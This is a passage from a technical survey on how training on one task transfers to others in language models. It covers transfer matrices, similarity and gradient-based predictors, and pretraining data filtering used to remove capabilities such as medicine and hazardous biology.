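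*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split using 3,000 examples from each of six domains and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Math, code and science gained from practice in other domains. Logic, simulation (working out what a program will output) and questions about tables gained little unless the models practiced them directly. Both teams suspect pretraining is the reason. The models had probably read a great deal of math, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning could bring out what they already knew.

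If this is correct, the math column could predict well how easily math returns after unlearning, but poorly how easily it returns after data filtering. A model whose math was only hidden might regain it from training on almost any task. But a model that had never read any math would have little for other training to bring out, much like these models with puzzles.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. All four copies began as the same model, yet their math scores after the first training step ranged from 36.4 to 41.8. The copy trained on science finished with a higher math score than the copy trained on logic, 62.6 against 60.6, even though logic training seems to have helped math 3.4 points more. Measuring all gains from one shared baseline would remove this contradiction.

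### Asymmetry, and what can cause it

Training on puzzles raised science scores by 18.5 points, while training on science raised puzzle scores by 2.3. This difference may have little to do with how the two tasks are related, because science scores improved with every kind of training and puzzle scores improved with hardly any. Before concluding that one capability builds on another, a developer should compare each gain with the gains that other kinds of training produced on the same task.

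Researchers also need a statistical test that matches their question. Siboni and Rostami tested whether transfer between their eight types of exercise was equal in both directions, by recomputing the differences on resampled sets of training mixtures. They point out that randomly shuffling the matrix would instead test whether the two directions are more alike than chance. The largest difference they found was between multi-hop questions and "why" questions, where transfer from multi-hop to "why" was 8.16 points higher than the reverse (95% interval 5.71 to 10.51). The same pair had the largest difference in all three versions of their experiment, one of which used a different model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

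An often-quoted asymmetry between code and math is harder to interpret. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. Training on code raised accuracy on school math problems from 9.78% to 19.18%, whereas training on math lowered accuracy on code by 1.05 points. They generally tested on 2,000 questions, where a score near 21% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the loss in code may be noise, but the gain in math is much too large to be.

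The gain in school math from training on code may have little to do with programming. Training on arithmetic with large numbers raised the school math score by only 3.64 points, while training on the sentiment of product reviews raised it by 4.81. Krishna and colleagues suggest that answer length matters. The arithmetic dataset has very short answers, while the code dataset has long ones, closer in length to worked math solutions. A model that learns to answer briefly may stop writing out the steps it needs.

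The mix of labels can matter just as much. Training on the original product reviews, about 20% of which were negative, raised accuracy on film reviews from 51.45 to 77.15. When the researchers increased the negative share to 50%, accuracy rose only to 57.80, so about three quarters of the transfer disappeared even though the task and subject were the same.

### When the same pair changes sign

Training on math can improve or worsen a model's coding, depending on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math questions, using either reinforcement learning or *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples were correct solutions written by a larger model, in two versions, with and without a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.

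| Training on math | Math average | LiveCodeBench (code) | Non-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 40.6 | 53.2 |

Math training lowered the code score by 7.8 points when the model imitated long solutions, but raised it by 10.9 points when the model learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Scores on non-reasoning tests, which include following instructions and answering questions in conversation, also fell with imitation and rose with reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less than imitation did, which may explain why it harmed other skills less. Among more than 20 released models, those tuned with reinforcement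 learning also transferred better.

To compare those models, they defined a *Transferability Index*:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on math tests).

A positive index means that the average score on the other tests rose along with math. Because the index divides by the gain in math, a small gain there inflates it. The model that imitated solutions without long reasoning scored +741.5 on the other reasoning tests, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored only +79.6. Yet the first model got worse on two of the four tests, and the second improved on all four. Almost all of the first model's average gain came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, and its relative gain in math was only 18%. Ranking models by this index would have favored the worse one, so it is safer to report the change on each test.

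The sign of transfer can change even when the training method stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that math training raised the science score of a fresh model by 9 points. But when a model had already been trained on science, math training lowered its science score from 38.3 to 25.4. Training on math first and then science gave a science score of 40.8. Training on a mixture of math, science and logic also avoided the drop, scoring 40.0 on science and 95.4 on logic, compared with 88.1 on logic for logic training alone. One model can therefore learn both science and math, even though training on math second lowers its science score. A forecast based on transfer in a weak model may get the sign wrong for a strong one.

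A negative entry can be evidence of entanglement. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 400 internal components that mattered most for each of several tasks. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to damage the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance, so the sharing seems to have caused some of the damage. This fits the evidence from toy networks that sharing between tasks can show up as negative transfer.

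Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either a general set of math problems or a harder selection. The model trained on the harder problems scored 5.9 points higher on a math competition but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Scores on LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems, differed by only 0.4 points. A single entry for "math to code" would hide these differences. The scores are each model's best during 200 training steps. With the harder problems, HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps, so a matrix of final scores would probably show a larger loss.

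### Specialists that fail outside their domain

Much heavier training can apparently eliminate transfer. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes on worked solutions to either math or programming problems. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), far more than in the other studies. The largest math model solved 92.5% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, but none of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The largest code model solved 60.3% of LiveCodeBench but only 0.1% of MATH-500. The smaller models also failed outside the domain they were trained on.

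These near-zero scores may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, so they may be weaker evidence that math and code are separable than they appear. An answer on the math test counts only if it is in a marked box, and a program on the code test must be in a marked block. Before this training, the largest model scored 13.6% on MATH-500 under the strict rules and 56.5% when a more lenient program searched its whole output for the answer. Hassid and colleagues give lenient scores only for the untuned models, so it is unclear whether their code model lost its math ability or still works out the answers but presents them in the wrong way. The scores would be useful evidence about a capability limit only if the model lost the ability.

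The source of the training signal can also determine how far transfer spreads. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to the possible tokens at each step. When student and teacher came from the same base model, training on math prompts alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in code. With a teacher from a different base model, math prompts improved code much less than code prompts did. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score even when all the prompts were about math.

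In these experiments, a "math to science" entry partly measures what the teacher knows. This affects the return forecast because a developer who limits a model's capability and then trains the model with an unrestricted teacher from the same family might restore that capability, even if every prompt is harmless. Li and colleagues did not test this case, but they warn against treating the choice of prompts as a safety boundary.

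### New ability or old ability

Donoway and colleagues' warning that training may only bring out a hidden ability applies to several measured gains. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, using no problems from MATH-500. Its score on that test rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But according to the paper, part of the gain came from learning to follow the answer template, which the original model often ignored. Lenient scoring alone raised the score of Hassid and colleagues' largest untuned model by 43 points on the same test.

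Format is only the simplest thing that can transfer between tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the responses, improved math and code nearly as much as training on math with checked answers did. The chat prompts can't have taught the model much math, so most of the gain probably came from abilities it already had. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When the reward came from checking answers, open-ended writing improved only up to a point, whatever the prompts.

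One way to separate the two explanations is to let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes an existing ability more reliable, the original model should catch up with the trained one when k is large. Cheng and colleagues found that the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up on competition math at 64 attempts. On logic puzzles that were probably rare in pretraining, however, the trained model solved problems that the original could not. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original on both kinds of problem. Cheng and colleagues advise caution in using pass@k, which also depends on how randomly the models choose their words.

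### What a matrix must control for

The most useful control would be a placebo training run on unrelated content with the same answer format, answer length and mix of labels. Only transfer beyond what the placebo produces would count as evidence of a specific link between two tasks. Puzzle training can serve as a rough placebo in the results of Yang and colleagues, where it added 18.2 points to math. If puzzles have no special connection to math, that gain is the effect of practice in general. Subtracting it from the other gains on math leaves 7.5 points for math training, 6.0 for logic and 2.6 for science. These are much smaller than the raw gains, though the subtraction may remove too much, because puzzles and math could share some real reasoning skills.

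Researchers should accept correct answers in any format and let the model finish its answer. They should also compare the original and trained models over one attempt and over many, test each domain at several levels of difficulty, and report the results separately. Using several random seeds and a shared baseline would show which differences are larger than the noise.

The training used to measure transfer should match the decision that the forecast will inform. For the return forecast, the developer should use the method, amount of training and kind of teacher it expects to use after the limit, and measure the final model rather than the best checkpoint. Both forecasts should use the model the developer wants to limit, or one of similar size and pretraining, because a difference in either could change whether transfer is positive or negative. With unlearning, the developer can repeat the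 measurement after applying the limit. With data filtering, repeating it would require pretraining another model, so a small filtered model may be the only affordable substitute.

Even a well-controlled matrix would need testing against actual removals of capabilities. Existing matrices have mostly been shown to help with choosing training data. For example, *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) used estimates of transfer among six domains to choose what a model would train on next, and raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules. A schedule like this can succeed as long as it usually picks helpful data. A developer planning a capability limit needs to know how much of one capability will be lost when another is removed, and none of these studies removed a capability to measure that.

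## Task similarity and gradient conflict as predictors

Building a transfer matrix takes at least one training run per task, and more for every extra seed, training method or model size. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that predict its entries but take less compute. The best-known ones date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers mainly wanted to choose an image network to reuse or decide which tasks to train together. These scores weren't designed to predict how much limiting one capability would weaken others, and most of the tests used networks far smaller than current language models.

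### Comparing tasks and models

*Task2Vec* turns a task into a list of numbers showing which parts of a fixed reference network the task relies on. Its developers take a "probe network" already trained on ImageNet, a large picture collection, and retrain only its final layer on the new task. They then estimate how strongly the network's answers depend on each of the other weights. This quantity is a diagonal entry of the *Fisher information matrix*:

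F_w = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)².

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to answer y for image x. The average is over the images and, for each image, over the answers weighted by p(y|x). Averaging F_w within each filter, a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern, then gives the task one number per filter.

Some filters matter for almost every task and would make all tasks look alike, so before comparing two tasks, the method divides each filter's value for each task by the sum of its values for both. Suppose three filters have values of 100, 4 and 1 for task A, and 100, 1 and 4 for task B. The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.999. Division changes the lists to (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.61, or a distance of 0.39.

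This distance is the same in both directions. To predict transfer, the developers subtract a bonus for complex source tasks:

d(A→B) = d(A, B) − α d(A, 0),

where 0 is a trivial task and α is a constant, for which 0.15 worked best. A smaller value predicts more transfer. But the difference between d(A→B) and d(B→A) depends only on how complex each task is, so the more complex task always comes out as the better source. If algebra is more complex than arithmetic, the formula favors transfer from algebra to arithmetic, even though arithmetic is the prerequisite.

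More recently, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found modest support for the embeddings. It used them to choose a dataset for a model to train on before its target task, and on average they ranked the best dataset higher than ordering by size did. A version built from squared gradients that the training software already stores did better still, so the score can take almost no extra compute. However, dataset size is a weak baseline, and picking a helpful dataset is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

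LEEP ("log expected empirical prediction") needs no training on the target task at all. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start with a classifier trained on a source task and run it on labelled examples of the target task. They record the probability p(z|x) that it gives to each of its own labels z, however irrelevant those are. From these probabilities they estimate P(y|z), how often target label y goes with source label z. They then predict each target label by way of the source labels and average the log probability of the correct one:

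LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) p(z|xᵢ).

For example, suppose a classifier trained only to label images "truck" or "cat" is run on equal numbers of buses and tigers. It gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for every bus and 0.1 for every tiger. P(bus|truck) is then 0.9 and P(bus|cat) is 0.1, so the correct label for a bus gets a probability of 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.82. The correct label for a tiger also gets 0.82, so LEEP is log 0.82 = −0.20. A classifier that gave buses and tigers the same probabilities would score log 0.5 = −0.69.

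On 200 random image classification tasks, LEEP correlated with accuracy after transfer at 0.94 to 0.98. But the tasks had anywhere from 2 to 100 classes, and both LEEP and accuracy tend to fall as more classes make a correct guess less likely, so some of the correlation may only reflect the number of classes. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of classes and used few examples, the correlations fell to between 0.34 and 0.80. LEEP also estimates how well a model will do on the target task, not how much training on the source helped, so an easy target can score well with almost any source.

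Another approach compares two trained models by their internal responses. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, borrowed it from neuroscience. They showed 500 images to 20 networks from the Taskonomy project, each trained on a different task. For every pair of images, they calculated how differently each network responded to the two, as 1 minus the correlation between the responses. This gives 124,750 differences per network. The similarity of two networks is the rank correlation between their lists of differences, which is high when the pairs that differ most in one network also differ most in the other.

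Across 17 tasks, this similarity correlated with measured transfer at 0.70 on average. The highest-scoring source was the best one for 7 tasks and among the best five for 16. Much smaller networks, trained on about 10,000 images, gave similar rankings. For a capability limit, one drawback is that the score has a single value per pair of tasks, so it can't give separate cost and return forecasts. The score also depends on the layer, since nearly all the networks looked alike in the early layers and differed by task only in deeper ones. A developer with a single language model would also first need to fine-tune a copy for each capability, which is most of the work of building a transfer matrix.

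### Scores from gradients

*Lookahead affinity* measures all the tasks during one shared training run. At each step, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, record the loss on task B, make a trial step using only task A's gradient, and measure the loss on B again with the same batch of examples. The affinity is

Z(A→B) = 1 − (loss on B after the step) / (loss on B before it).

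If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity is 0.01. The method averages these values over the training run and groups the tasks that help each other most. On the Taskonomy images, its groups had a 10.0% lower test loss than one network trained on all the tasks, and it was 11.6 times faster than an earlier way of finding groups. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) instead trained a model to predict how much tasks gain from joint training, to avoid training a network for every possible group.

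For a small step, the loss on B falls by about η (g_A · g_B), so

Z(A→B) ≈ η (g_A · g_B) / (loss on B).

To first order, then, the affinities in the two directions differ only in size, because the losses differ. Fifty and colleagues also give simple examples in which the partner with the higher affinity produces the worse result. They guarantee that this won't happen only for a single step, and only if the loss is bowl-shaped and other conditions hold.

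The *gradient cosine* is the dot product of two tasks' gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 5 / (√10 × √5) = 0.71. Research on joint training has often treated a negative cosine as a problem to fix. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces task A's gradient g_A with g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B whenever its cosine with task B's gradient g_B is negative, which removes the part of A's step that would harm B.

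### Transfer does not predict joint training

Lookahead affinity and the gradient cosine describe tasks that share one network, while Taskonomy's matrix describes how useful one network's features are for a second task. Standley and colleagues tested whether the two relations agree, using Taskonomy's images and five of its tasks: semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to), depth, surface normals, keypoints and edges.

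They trained a network on each of the ten possible task pairs and compared its loss on each task with that of a half-size network trained on that task alone. They did this with a small network of about 4 million weights and a large one of 16.5 million. The table gives both kinds of affinity in percent, averaged over the two directions.

| Pair | Transfer | Joint training, small | Joint training, large |
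|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, normals | 1.92 | −0.5 | +4.2 |
| Segmentation, normals | 1.83 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| Segmentation, depth | 1.74 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| Segmentation, keypoints | 0.72 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Segmentation, edges | 0.70 | −15.8 | +13.9 |
| Depth, edges | 0.47 | +1.4 | +12.2 |
| Depth, keypoints | 0.41 | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| Keypoints, edges | 0.23 | −2.0 | +29.0 |
| Normals, edges | 0.12 | +4.0 | +33.4 |
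| Normals, keypoints | 0.09 | +0.7 | +39.4 |

The three task pairs with the most transfer all performed slightly worse when trained together in the small network. Standley and colleagues report a correlation between transfer and the effect of joint training of −0.12 for the small network (p = 0.74) and −0.14 for the large one. The correlation was −0.24 when they used a twentieth of the data, and −0.15 with a different set of five tasks. The effects of joint training in the small and large networks correlated at only 0.08.

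With only ten task pairs, a single pair can change the correlation a lot. In the small network, leaving out the one extreme pair, segmentation and edges, changes it from −0.12 to −0.54. For the large network, the reported correlation is −0.14, but the values in the table give about −0.65. The size of the correlation is therefore very uncertain, but there is no sign that pairs with more transfer do better in joint training.

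Whether transfer predicts how well two tasks share a network matters for limiting a capability, because unlearning starts from one network that has learned both tasks. If transfer can't predict this, it would be risky to assume that it predicts how well unlearning can remove one task without harming the other.

These results cover only five vision tasks, so they support few broader conclusions. They refute the assumption that tasks related in one sense are related in every sense, but nobody removed a task from these networks. Each task also had its own output layers, whereas a language model uses the same ones for everything. Competition for weights may matter less in large models, since joint training caused an average loss of 1.2% in the small network but an average gain of 13.5% in the large one. The relations between tasks were not pure noise, because in the large network the effects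 measured with a twentieth of the data correlated at 0.56 with those measured with all of it. A developer who measures tasks in a network of the right size may therefore learn something from a fraction of the data.

### Gradients need comparable examples

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that the gradient cosine reveals how two tasks are related only if both gradients come from the same examples. Their tasks were to predict properties of molecules, such as whether a drug causes a certain kind of side effect. For each pair of properties, they compared the gradient cosine with the correlation between the measured properties.

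On a dataset that lists 27 kinds of side effect for each of 1,427 drugs, the two correlated at r = 0.94. The correlations were weaker on two other datasets with complete overlap, at 0.65 and 0.70. Zhang and Cheng then artificially reduced the overlap, which they defined as the number of molecules that both tasks use divided by the number that either uses. The correlation in that experiment started at 0.79.

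| Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng recommend an overlap of at least 40%. The exact threshold is doubtful even for molecules, because the property correlations are also calculated from the shared molecules and become noisy when there are few of them. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this noise. The comparison also concerns correlated labels, which are not the same as transfer. However, in a separate test on 66 pairs of toxicity tasks, the gradient cosine correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of joint training.

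The stronger claim, that gradients from separate examples contain no information about how tasks are related, seems wrong. If two tasks draw separate samples from the same population, the dot product of the sampled gradients still equals the true dot product on average. Using separate examples makes the estimate noisier, but more data can reduce that noise. The problem is harder when the tasks draw on different populations, because then differences between the tasks can't be separated from differences between their examples.

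Language model tasks usually draw on different texts. For example, reports on how to exploit a software flaw differ from ordinary program code, and virology papers differ from school biology texts. A high cosine similarity between either pair could come from shared knowledge or only from shared vocabulary and layout. Zhang and Cheng note that language tasks from different collections may have no overlap, and that their threshold would need separate testing in such cases.

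The reason for the alignment doesn't affect the first-order damage that unlearning does to the loss on those texts. The reason matters when a developer wants to draw conclusions about the skills behind the texts, such as whether the damage will also appear in a new format. Giving both tasks the same inputs would help. For example, a developer could ask a model to repair and to exploit the same flaws in a set of programs, then compare the gradients of the two answers. Siboni and Rostami's exercises come close to this design, because all eight types came from one collection of papers.

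### Conflict and performance on new examples

Gradients describe how training lowers the loss on the training examples, but developers care about performance on new ones. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained models on each of three image-classification tasks together with randomly chosen partner tasks, in groups of 2 to 20. When a task's gradient agreed less with the combined gradient of its group, several signs of healthy training got worse. For instance, the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. But agreement had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the task of distinguishing kinds of fish, the group with the least agreement produced the highest accuracy.

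This result is weaker evidence against using the cosine between two tasks than it might seem. The combined gradient includes the task's own gradient, so the agreement between them falls automatically as the group grows. If the tasks' gradients were unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between a task's gradient and the combined one would be 0.71 in a group of two and 0.22 in a group of twenty. The tasks also shared no images, and Zhang and Cheng would expect gradients to be uninformative in that case.

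A simpler experiment by Mueller and colleagues avoids the first problem. They split a collection of clothing pictures in half and trained a network on both halves. Compared with training on the first half alone, accuracy on that half rose when the second half had correct labels and fell when its labels were random. Yet in both cases the measures of healthy training were as good as or better than when the network learned the first half alone, so a developer could not have used those measures alone to tell whether the second half was helping or hurting.

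The accuracy gap appeared early, while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. Standley and colleagues likewise found that the losses of 36 networks after training on a fifth of the data correlated at 0.49 with their final losses. Short training runs may therefore be a better shortcut than gradient scores. They take more compute, but they directly measure performance on new examples and can show when one task's effect on another differs from the reverse effect.

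### Overlap between important components

Tests on language models have looked at where tasks overlap inside the network. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* linked damage from fine-tuning to components that tasks share. It covered sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. To find which connections between components a task depends on, the researchers ran a model on an ordinary input and on a copy with the key information hidden, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. They then multiplied the change in each connection's signal by the gradient of the model's score with respect to that signal. A large product means the connection is important to the task.

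The overlap between two tasks was measured by how many of their 400 highest-scoring connections they shared. As a check, replacing the signals on a task's 400 connections with those from the altered input lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%, so the method finds important parts of the network but doesn't isolate a task neatly.

The reported link between overlap and damage appears in all four models, across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, Llama 2 7B, with a correlation of about −0.3 in the listed results. A review dataset shared 44.5% of its important connections with a question-answering dataset, yet fine-tuning on the reviews lowered the question-answering score by only 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the question-answering dataset lowered the score on a translation task by 88%, and the overlap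 between those two was 3.5%.

Overlap also doesn't predict whether training on one task will help or harm another. In Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on one set of reviews raised the score on another set by 52%, with an overlap of 40%. Fine-tuning on the second set lowered a translation score by 99%, with an overlap of 34%. The direction of the effect depends on whether the two tasks need the shared parts to do the same thing.

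Freezing the shared components gives stronger evidence that they matter. In nine tests on the two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, freezing them left the second task's score 2% to 84% higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. The researchers don't report a comparison with freezing equally many random components, which might also have protected the second task by limiting how much the model changed. The experiment is still closer to limiting a capability than a similarity score is, because it changes the network and measures the effect. A developer could use the same map before unlearning to see which components to leave alone and how much of the unwanted capability depends on them.

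## Leaving a capability out of training

If a developer removes every text on a subject before training a model, any ability the trained model has in that subject must have transferred from the rest of the training data. This is the cleanest test of separability. After unlearning, some of the damage may come from the unlearning method itself, and some of the ability may only be hidden.

The ability that remains in the forget domain after filtering shows how much a model can learn about it from the kept text, which matters for the return forecast. Any loss in the adjacent domain, compared with a model trained on everything, shows how much the removed text contributed there, which the cost forecast is meant to predict. But filters miss some text, so part of the remaining ability may come from what they missed. Researchers also tend to replace the removed text with other text so that training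 lasts just as long, and the adjacent domain may lose from the removal and gain from the replacement.

A model can gain much of a left-out capability through transfer from other training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on synthetic children's stories and left out certain topics. A model that had never read a story about deadlines did as well on such stories as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, presumably because most of what makes them predictable also appears in other stories. Medicine was much harder to learn from other text.

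### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three filters. *Document filtering* discards every page a classifier labels as medical. The other two filters work on individual tokens. *Loss masking* keeps medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

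Filtering tokens makes sense because medical content is scattered across documents. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the rest. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods on models with 521 million parameters, setting the filters to remove from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology than document filtering did.

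The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other subjects. In open-ended answers, the token-filtered models were about ten times less likely to be correct about medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them defined a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It had apparently learned the temperature meaning of "cold" from the remaining text, but little about the illness.

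### Compute slowdown

Exam scores near chance can't show which filter removed more, and differences in loss are hard to interpret. Rathi and Radford therefore convert loss into compute. They plot medical loss against training compute for unfiltered models of several sizes. For a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they look up the compute C_b with which an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss. The *compute slowdown* is

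slowdown = C_f / C_b.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 then means that the filtered model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model √30 ≈ 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the stated range has 61 million, so the exact figure probably depends on extrapolating the curve below that size. Without extrapolation, the slowdown would still be at least about 900.

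The slowdown grew with model size under every filter. Medical loss fell as the filtered models grew, but more slowly than it did for unfiltered models. Suppose the loss is aC^(−α) for unfiltered models and bC^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is compute and β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − β/α).

If β is half of α, training with a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. But C_b, the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well, also becomes ten times larger. The filtered model therefore gets better at predicting medical text even as it falls further behind an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. A developer who needs an ability to stay below a fixed level can't rely on a growing slowdown.

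### Why the gap grew, and whether it should keep growing

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept virology and left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As the models grew, filtering put them further behind on the removed subjects and made little difference to the rest. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language structure, which it can learn from other text. They suggest that a larger model also learns details specific to the subject, which other text doesn't contain.

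Protein models show a similar pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without (the filtered models). They used the models to rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory results. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. Non-viral data therefore accounted for about 36% of the improvement (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23.

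Transfer in these models was mainly from non-viral proteins to viral ones. Removing viral proteins from training changed the loss on non-viral ones by at most 0.008. Transfer also depended on the property being predicted. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral protein stability. A plausible reason is that stability depends on physics that all proteins share.

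The trend may not continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a subject from a few examples that slip through the filter, or from material that a user supplies. A strong model can also infer some of what was left out. The gap should be most reliable for arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from other text, such as the side effects of a particular drug, and least reliable for conclusions that follow from what the model has read. The experiments provide little evidence about such conclusions because they mostly measured loss and short answers in models too small for long chains of reasoning.

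### What biology loses

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment and reported figures for the harm to biology. Their document filter removed 20% of all tokens, and their token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filter.

| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
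|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 113 million | Token | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 521 million | Document | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 521 million | Token | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1,030 million | Document | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million | Token | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

The loss on biology rose by roughly a third as much as the loss on medicine, while other subjects barely changed. This ratio of biology loss to medicine loss was almost the same for the two filters at each size. In this rerun, token filtering removed more medical ability, but the loss on biology rose about in proportion, so token filtering doesn't look more selective. This supports token filtering less strongly than Rathi and Radford's own result does, although they compared filters at equal medical loss and measured loss on research articles, not exam answers.

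The rise in medical loss under document filtering also didn't grow with model size. This is compatible with a slowdown that does grow with model size, because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. The same gap in loss can therefore correspond to a larger gap in compute for a larger model.

Some of the drop in biology performance comes from which subjects the developer counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford included human physiology, virology and immunology, but not non-medical genetics or biochemistry. A model will therefore score lower on a biology exam that includes physiology questions, even if the filter makes no mistakes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out a larger share of tokens removed more of the medical capability but also raised the loss on everything else. Larger models partly made up for this, probably because they can learn the kept subjects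 from the remaining text.

Neither Glarou and Jaggi nor Rathi and Radford measured transfer from medicine to biology before filtering the training data. The pattern of damage fits what one would expect from a forecast based on transfer, but it doesn't test whether that forecast could have predicted how large the damage would be.

### Hazardous biology and weapons knowledge

Medicine is a stand-in for knowledge that developers might want to leave out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case, hazardous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructional and specialist text. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms.

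Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept about half, so it removed 5% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other asks the model to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the first version and at chance on the second. They showed no overall decline in general knowledge,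 common sense or reading comprehension.

Replacement text may have limited the side effects of filtering. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A developer could do this too, but the result then shows the effect of replacing hazardous science with harmless science, not of only removing it.

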